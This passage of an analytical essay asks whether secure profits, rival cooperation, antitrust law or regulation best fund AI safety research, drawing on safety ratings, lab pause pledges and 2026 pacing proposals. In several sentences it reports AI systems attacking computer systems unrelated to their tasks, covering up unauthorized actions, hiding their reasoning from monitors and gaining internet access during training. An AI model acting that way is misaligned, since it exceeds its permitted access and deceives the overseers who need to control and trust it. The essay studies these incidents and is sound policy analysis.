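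A developer with little future profit to protect resembles Keeley's bank with a low-value charter. Limited liability works somewhat like the bank's deposit insurance, because in both cases others bear losses that the owners cannot cover. Reducing competition to raise the developer's future profit is one solution, but making owners risk more of their own money addresses the same problem.

The conditions favor competition when customers can see and value safety, and some protection from competition when precautions benefit only outsiders. That protection helps only if the developer has another reason to take those precautions. A New York garage with loyal customers, for example, still had a legal duty to fail cars with excessive emissions.

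Like the airline and workplace injury studies, these studies measure safe operation more than safety research. In AI, the nearest equivalent to safe operation is running existing safety tests properly before releasing a model, and developers may do that well without looking for better tests. In the 1990s hospital study, the technology that was reducing heart attack deaths came largely from outside the hospitals it compared. The study measured how well those hospitals treated patients with the methods available, so it provides little evidence about what kind of market would have produced better methods.

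## How AI developers with different finances have treated safety research

If secure profits lead to safety research, developers with profitable parent companies should do more of it than developers that depend on AI revenue and investors' money. Google DeepMind and the AI teams at Meta and Microsoft have such backing, while OpenAI and Anthropic do not. xAI is hard to classify because it can also draw on Elon Musk's other companies.

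### Safety ratings

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In it, seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on the evidence available by early June.

| Developer | Main source of money | Overall score (4.0 is an A) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
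|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customers and investors | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | Customers and investors | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Parent company | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | Its own advertising business | 1.32 | C− | F |
| xAI | Investors and Musk's other companies | 0.65 | D | F |

The last column covers each company's plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The two developers with the least secure profits come first, although no developer did well in that column. Microsoft is not among the nine companies.

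Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, two of the Chinese companies, are useful to compare because they face the same regulators. Alibaba Cloud, which belongs to a large e-commerce group, scored 0.87, and Z.ai, which has no such parent, scored 0.88. The reviewers thought both ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation.

However, the index is a poor measure of research. Only two of its 37 indicators cover safety research: a company's own technical work and its support for outside researchers. Ten cover information sharing, including whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A developer that did excellent research in private could therefore score worse than one that did less and published all of it. The scores also do not certify how safely a model behaves in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

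A company's rating can change while its funding source stays the same. Meta was sixth in the December 2025 ranking that Fortune (2025) reported and fourth by July, after it published a more detailed safety framework.

### Computing power, money and papers

Budgets would be a better guide to research, but developers disclose little about them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports one of the few public figures, Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20.

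Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research and development, which is only a guess, 6 percent of that half would be about $300 million a quarter, or almost 2 percent of the company's sales.

A share of computing power can be misleading. One week may not be typical. Anthropic also cautions, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model. If a developer doubled its other research computing and left its safety work unchanged, the safety share would fall from 6 to about 3 percent. The 6 percent figure is Anthropic's own estimate, though Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier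 labs* includes a plan to let outside evaluators monitor such numbers.

Deciding what counts as safety work is also hard. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully may both reduce accidents and improve the product. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose rules for sorting a company's computing by purpose. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let a company relabel capability research as safety. Their rules also ignore activities that need little computing power. That makes sense for limiting the pace of AI development, but it would leave out much of the safety research that depends mainly on people's time. Counting staff would include that work, but someone would still have to decide which researchers to count.

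Published papers are easier to count. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 50 posts from its alignment team, 39 from the team that tests models for dangerous abilities and 35 from its interpretability team. The total of 124 is weak evidence of how good or how long-term the work is, and a team can raise its count by splitting one project into three posts. Comparing companies by this count would also favor the more open ones, as the ratings do.

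Funding for outside researchers is usually public, but the amounts can be small. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to a fund for independent alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That equals about 100 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

A rich parent company should help most when safety work takes computing power away from paying customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that must take extra computing power for safety from either customers or capability research. In the example that starts with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, taking computing power from customers, mostly early on, lowers the probability to 51 percent. This is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts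 capability research.

If Anthropic gave up 5 percent of its third-quarter sales to free computing power this way, it would lose $850 million, about a third of its adjusted profit for the quarter. The same amount is less than 1 percent of a quarter's revenue for Google's parent company. Google DeepMind could therefore afford this kind of safety research much more easily than Anthropic, but there is no public evidence that it does more.

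### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. This was about as close as a leading developer has come to reserving resources specifically for long-horizon safety research.

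The promise was smaller than it sounds because it covered a fixed amount of computing power and OpenAI was growing fast. Josh You estimates that the company's spending on computing has roughly tripled each year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, an amount that started as 20 percent of the total would fall to less than 7 percent after one year and less than 1 percent after three.

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, when the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That month, people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the share of computing power OpenAI had promised. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its other research groups.

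Competition is a plausible explanation, since the chips the team used were unavailable for OpenAI's products. But the team's leader, Sutskever, was also one of the directors who voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and the team might then have lost support even if OpenAI had been a profitable monopoly.

Later events make a purely personal explanation less likely. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic研究员放弃股权辞职* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that OpenAI has since closed two more safety teams, AGI Readiness and, in February 2026, Mission Alignment. OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, and a statement that its work was free of the need for financial returns. One would expect these changes from a company that needs investors. But closing a team does not always end its research, and OpenAI still came second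 in the 2026 ratings.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Anthropic's first such document, from 2023, was unusually strict. It committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models whenever the models' abilities exceeded what its safety procedures could handle.

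Anthropic dropped this commitment on February 24, 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company now promises to delay a model as needed only if it believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe depends on what several developers do, so strict precautions by one alone could be counterproductive.

Anthropic has written that it would be more willing to wait if it were well ahead. This is direct evidence for the fourth premise, that a developer with no close rivals rushes less. But Anthropic has not shown that it would wait, and a company could always decide that its lead was too small to count.

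Anthropic also gave a technical reason, according to 虎嗅网, which was that the boundaries between levels of danger had proved less clear than it expected, making a rigid rule impractical. 虎嗅网 asks why Anthropic had advertised the rule for more than two years if the boundaries were always unclear. It also points out that Anthropic had signed contracts for computing power that could cost up to $517 billion, which would make slowing down expensive. The technical and financial explanations could both be true, because a company under pressure to keep going has more reason to notice problems with a rule that would stop it.

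Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, blamed competition. He called the company by far the most responsible developer but thought even the safest developer could not stay safe in a race. He had worked there for only four months, so he could not have been there for the original decision. But he left two months before he would have received his first shares, which suggests he was sincere.

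Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, as did OpenAI. The first two have rich parent companies, so a lack of secure profits was probably not the main cause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the voluntary system as eroding before governments have replaced it. Some of the companies made their new promises depend on what competitors do. Even if a parent company can cover the cost of a delay, a rival could overtake the developer in the meantime.

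Written promises also don't fully record what a company does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's reply to a critic. Amodei defends the new policy as more flexible and lists steps that cost the company money, including strict filters against help with biological weapons, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. The filters mainly protect people who are not Anthropic's customers, and the company adopted them in a very competitive market.

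### Two interpretability teams change direction

The clearest retreat from long-horizon research came on December 3, 2026, when Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced that Anthropic's interpretability team would concentrate on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had spent years trying to explain fully how neural networks work by breaking them into parts that people can understand. It would still do some basic research on how models think and how training shapes them.

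Lindsey gives several reasons:

- Developers can often catch bad behavior by reading the reasoning a model writes out, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported a similar change in its own models. Methods that look inside a model have therefore become more urgent.
- Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Somebody has to find out why, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking."
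- A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating its internal activity into ordinary text is going better. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, although they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, so Anthropic's finances may not explain this one, even though an investor who wanted quick results would welcome it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and their colleagues explained that they had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific safety problems and checking their progress with experiments. They were disappointed with what the ambitious approach had achieved, and they thought that most existing techniques struggled with the behavior that now mattered.

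A change in technical judgment explains both decisions quite well, and a shortage of money is not needed to explain either, since the team with the richer parent changed first. The teams also influenced each other. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda says one of the projects that shaped his thinking was Anthropic's study of whether a Claude model could tell it was being tested.

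Competition may still have mattered by leaving too little time for long projects. Suppose a ten-year project would halve the risk from very powerful AI but has only a 10 percent chance of finishing before such AI arrives. On average, it removes 5 percent of the risk. An 18-month project that would remove a tenth of the risk, with an 80 percent chance of finishing in time, removes 8 percent on average and is the better choice. If the whole industry slowed down enough to give the ten-year project a 40 percent chance, it would remove 20 percent on average and be much better than the short one. A larger budget for one developer would not change the comparison unless it made the long project faster.

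Amodei described interpretability in 2025 as something to achieve before models became overwhelmingly powerful. A team that believes it has only a few years will avoid research that takes ten, however secure its funding is. This seriously weakens the premise that secure profits pay for slow research, because a profitable developer must also believe it has time. A monopolist with no rivals anywhere could give itself that time, but Google has rivals, so its wealth alone is not enough.

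### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, the company said its frontier training now runs without a live internet connection.

OpenAI was losing more than $3 billion a month at the time and had several close rivals, so the simplest version of the case for concentration implies that it would not have paused. But pausing put it at only a fairly small disadvantage. In Gan's illustrative model of an AI race, losing 11 days would reduce a lab's odds against a rival by less than 3 percent. Customers could also keep using the models OpenAI had already released. The pause shows that a developer in a race can stop briefly to fix a specific danger, which is much easier than stopping for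 a year to do research that may fail.

OpenAI also had reasons to fear what would happen if it did nothing. Earlier that summer, a large group of its AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this episode one of his two main reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. The US government had shown in June that it would act, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of release. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so another accident would have come at a bad time.

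Nobody can say whether conscience, engineering judgment or public pressure decided the matter unless they know how OpenAI's managers weighed them. Public pressure would also work on a dominant developer, as long as the government was willing to act against the company.

### Whether safety wins customers

Amodei has long argued that competition can improve safety. He calls this a "race to the top," in which a developer shows that it can be careful and still succeed, so that others have to match it. The Future of Life Institute (2026) similarly hopes that its ratings will offset competitive pressure to put profits first by making safety practices visible.

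Anthropic is the best example in favor. It had the highest rating in 2026 and, by the third quarter, much more revenue than OpenAI. But its models were also very good at coding, and many customers would have bought them for that alone. A safety failure can reduce sales, as the Fable 5 suspension did. According to 虎嗅网, the financial research company Morningstar now treats that episode as a risk for investors.

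A reputation for safety can both win and lose business. According to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic built its safety image partly to strengthen its market position, including in defense, where it won a US military contract in July 2025. Anthropic later lost that business when it refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions, out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

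Customers and safety researchers may also mean different things by safety. Mills reports that some customers consider open-weight models safer, perhaps because they can run the models on their own computers and keep their data private. This privacy doesn't protect outsiders from someone who uses the same model to harm them. Trout finds more generally that markets discipline companies better for accidents that hurt their customers than for catastrophes that hurt everyone else.

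Some work on severe risks does fit a competitive business. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it paid to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached the goal on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic had called this a research problem with uncertain progress, so the work was more than routine testing. But it had a clear measure of success and a deadline less than a year away, which most long-horizon research lacks.

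Where safety does sell, the argument favors competition, because a careful developer can win its rivals' customers and a monopolist has none to win.

### Whether secure profits predict safety research

The five developers in the table are far too few to settle the question. If xAI counts as an independent company, the independents average 1.86 and the two developers with profitable parent businesses average 1.67, a gap of about 0.2. If xAI is grouped with those two instead, the averages are 2.47 and 1.33, a gap of more than 1.1.

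The two companies with profitable parents ranked third and fourth out of five. Even if they had ranked first and second, that would have been weak evidence that finances matter. Five companies make ten possible pairs, so these two would take the top two places one time in ten if finances made no difference.

Developers' safety grades do not consistently follow their finances. Meta, which has enormous profits from advertising, got an F for existential safety, while Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade in that category without secure profits. But Mistral, a French company with no rich parent, scored 0.33, the lowest of the nine, and Google DeepMind, which has one of the richest parents in the industry, scored higher than six of the others.

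The people who run a company may affect its safety research more than its finances do. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and researchers who care about safety have tended to follow them, which improves the company's safety research however it is funded. Trout suggests that young industries also attract overconfident founders, who may underestimate the danger whether or not they are making money. Such differences between founders and staff could hide a real effect of profits on safety research as easily as they could create the appearance of one.

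A better test would follow each developer over time, as Rose did with airlines. Anthropic has begun to disclose its quarterly profits and the share of research computing it uses for safety. If Anthropic and its rivals published both figures every quarter, researchers could see whether safety work grows when margins rise or whether the extra money goes into the next model.

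## Whether cooperation among rivals can do what a dominant firm would

A dominant developer takes into account losses that a competing firm would ignore because they fall on its rivals, and it has nobody to race. Rivals could try to get the same advantages by agreeing to fund safety research together and develop AI more slowly. If such agreements work, the case for concentration is much weaker, because customers could keep their choice of developers.

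### When joint research raises investment

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) provides the standard model of joint research. Two firms sell the same good. They first choose how much research to do and then, as in the Cournot model, how much to sell. Some of each firm's results leak, so research that cuts a firm's own unit cost by *x* also cuts its rival's by *sx*, where *s* is a share between 0 and 1.

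With the demand curve from the earlier examples (P = 100 − Q), the rival sells a third of a unit less when the researching firm's cost falls by 1, and two-thirds of a unit more when its own cost falls by 1. Research therefore hurts the rival if *s*, the share that leaks, is below one half, and helps the rival if *s* is above one half. Firms that plan their research together take this effect into account, while firms that decide separately ignore it. Joint planning therefore leads to more research than separate decisions when *s* is above one half, and less when it is below.

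Suppose each firm starts with a unit cost of 60 and pays 2*x*² for its research. Deciding separately, each firm chooses

*x* = 40(2 − *s*) / (18 − (2 − *s*)(1 + *s*)),

and if they plan research together but still compete for customers, each chooses

*x* = 40(1 + *s*) / (18 − (1 + *s*)²).

If they merge and keep both laboratories, the 18 in the second formula becomes 16.

| Cost reduction from each firm's research | 20% leaks | 50% leaks | 80% leaks |
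|---|---|---|---|
| Firms decide separately | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Firms plan research together but compete for customers | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Firms merge | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5.6 |

When 80 percent of a firm's research leaks to its rivals, firms that plan their research jointly do 86 percent as much of it as they would after a merger. Customers then pay about 67 per unit, compared with 75 after a merger and 70 without cooperation. These results are a good reason to prefer joint research to a monopoly, as long as the firms do not also use their meetings to fix prices.

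Safety methods spread easily, so they probably belong on the right side of the table. If developers can keep a method secret, however, rivals could use a joint program as cover for agreeing to do less safety research.

Joint research does not solve the problem of harm to outsiders. In the earlier example of an industry-wide accident, three rivals that split the cost would fund the same safety projects as a monopolist and turn down the same ones.

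### When two firms can keep to a slower pace

An agreement to go slowly is harder to keep than one to share costs, because a developer that secretly speeds up gains a lead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study when two profit-seeking firms can hold back without a government forcing them to.

In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is beyond what this knowledge can handle, and it would end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β. "Pacing" means that both firms advance at speed *g*, as fast as safety knowledge does.

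In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant λ a year whenever capability is beyond the safe level. Two firms that race together instead of pacing gain extra profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β) a year, and in return they accept the hazard. The result depends on how these compare:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing pays better than pacing even when both do it, so the firms cannot sustain a slower pace.
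- If λ is between that level and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing can last. Each firm will go slowly if it expects its rival to do the same, and race if it expects its rival to race.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing can last but permanent racing cannot. A firm in the lead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

If α is 0.4, β is 0.3 and *g* is 0.5, the cutoffs are hazards of 5 percent and 20 percent a year. Between them, the two firms could end up either pacing or racing, so public promises and agreements could make the most difference there. The firms can support pacing with the threat that if either speeds up, both will race from then on.

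Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. If *g* rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 2 and 8 percent, because keeping to the pace of safety research then means giving up less growth.

The threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, so Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 15 percent a year, their formula gives the longest period of secrecy that still allows pacing.

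| Hazard beyond the safe level (a year) | Longest secrecy at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 4% | None, since the firms race anyway |
| 5.5% | 4 months |
| 6% | 8 months |
| 8% | 2 years |
| 10% | 3 years and 4 months |
| 20% or more | Any length |

If developers could hide their best models for six months, pacing would survive at a hazard of 6 percent but not at 5.5 percent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten that time.

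The model probably makes cooperation look too easy. It has only two firms, and both know exactly how much capability is safe, a level that researchers currently dispute. In the version with secrecy, an AI system is harmless until its developer releases it, whereas several of the incidents in 2026 involved systems that were still in testing. On the other hand, the firms in the model care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the harm to society.

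### The proposals of 2026

In September 2026, Amodei proposed a three-step plan for "pacing the frontier". Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which would do the most to shorten the secrecy in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support for pacing.

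On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of checks:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
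2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or sets a minimum for safety research. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success in itself. Amodei's view seems closer to the truth, because in Gan's model of an AI race, a common safety requirement without a common speed limit leaves most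 of the danger.

Anthropic and OpenAI both went further on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a wider effort to pace the frontier. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable ones. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

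The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Waiting 14 days at each generation would add 12 weeks in total. Waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, a substantial delay, though the older models could keep doing research in the meantime. Anthropic could hardly wait that long by itself without losing its lead, which is the usual argument for a rule that also binds its rivals.

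OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the common measure, according to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a random pick from 10 equally likely words.

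A shared metric would make cheating easier to detect, but only if it tracked what makes models dangerous. Perplexity may not track this reliably, because reinforcement learning can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

### Whether rivals may lawfully agree to slow down

In the United States, an agreement to slow down could be illegal. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause is in form an agreement to restrict output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

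Safety might not be a defense even if a court did weigh benefits against harms. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harms are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a company that loses such a case can owe three times the damages, so its lawyers have good reason to advise against the risk.

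The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. It is low if each developer decides for itself under public pressure. Separate contracts with a common auditor, who tests models and tells developers when to stop, would be easier to defend than a direct agreement but still risky. Felstead observes that commitments, notifications, verification and penalties would make a pause more effective but would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an illegal agreement.

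Joint research is much safer legally than an agreement among companies to stop research. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires US courts to weigh the benefits of joint research ventures, and companies that notify the government of a venture can limit their liability to actual damages. These protections do not cover agreements to stop research.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Antitrust experts also disagree about the remedy. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which collects their answers, most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. The agencies could, for example, review a specific proposal and say whether they would challenge it. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse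 for standards that suppress competition. Another thought an exemption or guidance was necessary for any explicit coordination, and a third preferred regulation to either. Felstead also opposes a general exemption. He says the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop at specified levels of capability, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

Some safety practices can spread without any agreement. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries that applicants may praise a practice just to seem like a good fit for Anthropic. The mechanism also seems better suited to spreading a testing method than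 to getting companies to slow down, because a company that slows down can lose a lot of money.

### Who gains from a slower pace, and who decides it

Critics of pacing, including the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. In the earlier example, a developer with a four-month lead only just covered its training costs, because its earnings fell once a follower matched its model. If a rule halves everyone's speed, the follower needs eight months to match the model, and the leader makes a $3 billion profit. A common speed limit can therefore give leading developers some of the secure profits that advocates of concentration expect from a monopoly, without guaranteeing that they will spend them on safety.

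A limit that applies only to the most advanced models has the opposite effect. If the leader goes at half speed and the follower at full speed, the follower still matches the leader's current model in four months and catches up with the leader in eight. In a post on X preserved in The Code, one writer replies to the critics that Anthropic's preferred version of pacing works this way, and argues that it would hurt the leading labs' business and help their challengers, including makers of open-weight models. This is a strong reply to the charge of entrenchment, but the limit creates a safety problem, because once the follower catches up there are two developers at the frontier instead of one.

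Reporting and testing rules can also burden small companies. Some proposed laws apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether such thresholds spare them the cost of compliance.

Even a commercially neutral limit would leave open who should set it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and especially to giving so much influence to the head of the company that is winning. Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei published his first essay, so he had a financial interest in how people saw the company.

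Amodei replies in part that society must have a say, which is why he wants legislation. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not shield a company from lawsuits. These positions go against the interests of a company that only wanted protection. They do not settle Karpf's objection, since Amodei is still proposing the terms. But a monopolist would have even less standing to set the pace, because it could decide alone and in private, while rivals that want a common limit have to argue for it in public.

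### What parallel research is worth

Another weakness of both monopoly and close cooperation is that they can reduce the number of independent attempts to solve a problem. Suppose each of several safety projects has a 30 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds depends on how different they are. In the middle column of the table, the projects share an assumption that has a 50 percent chance of being right. If it is right, each project has a 60 percent chance of success, and if it is wrong, they all fail.

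| Number of projects | Unrelated approaches | Approaches that share an assumption | The same approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% | 30% |

Three unrelated projects are more likely to produce a success than five that share an assumption. Adding more projects to the middle column cannot raise the chance of a success above 50 percent.

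Competition does not guarantee variety. If one approach has a 30 percent chance of success and another has 20 percent, two rivals may both choose the better one, and their combined chance is still 30 percent. A monopolist or a joint program could fund both approaches and have a 44 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The rival interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind moved in the same direction within about a year.

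The advantage of having several organizations is that they can disagree about what is promising. Suppose each has a 30 percent chance of seeing the value of an unusual idea. A monopolist would fund it 30 percent of the time, while at least one of three independent funders would do so 66 percent of the time. A joint program in which every project needs a committee's approval would lose this advantage, but one that shared results and let each company choose its own projects could keep most of it.

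The same reasoning applies to outside checks. If an auditor misses a dangerous flaw 20 percent of the time, two auditors with unrelated methods will both miss it only 4 percent of the time, while two that run the same tests will still miss it 20 percent of the time. Common standards, like those the signers of the White House accord agreed to develop, would therefore be safer if they specified what a company has to show and let evaluators decide how to test it.

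### Public money and binding rules

Neither a monopolist nor a group of cooperating rivals has a commercial reason to do research that protects outsiders, so governments may have to pay for it or require it.

Public funding can support a project whose benefits no company could capture, such as the $1 billion safety project in the accident example. It does not depend on anyone's profits, and a government can split the money among several agencies so that one committee's mistake does not end a line of research. But legislators can cut a budget as easily as a chief executive can, and researchers outside the leading companies may lack access to the most advanced models or the computing power to study them. Public money also does not directly slow the race, although in Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety makes it easier for firms to hold back.

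A binding rule can slow every developer in a country, including those that would never join a voluntary agreement, and it removes most of the antitrust problem. Its main weakness is that governments act slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A law that names a particular test or level of capability could be out of date before it takes effect. Felstead thought in June that Congress was unlikely to act soon.

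A national rule also cannot bind foreign developers. Amodei argues that the United States can limit this problem by restricting exports of advanced chips to China while cooperating with it on safety. In a small step toward cooperation, the White House has agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could reduce the danger from an accident, but it would not reveal whether either country was secretly speeding up development.

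Public funding and binding rules work better together than separately. Researchers would still need funding if a limit on the pace of development gave them more time, and without that limit they may not have enough time to finish. Governments could raise the money with a levy on developers' sales. If the levy paid for research outside the companies, the law would also have to give those researchers access to the models they study.
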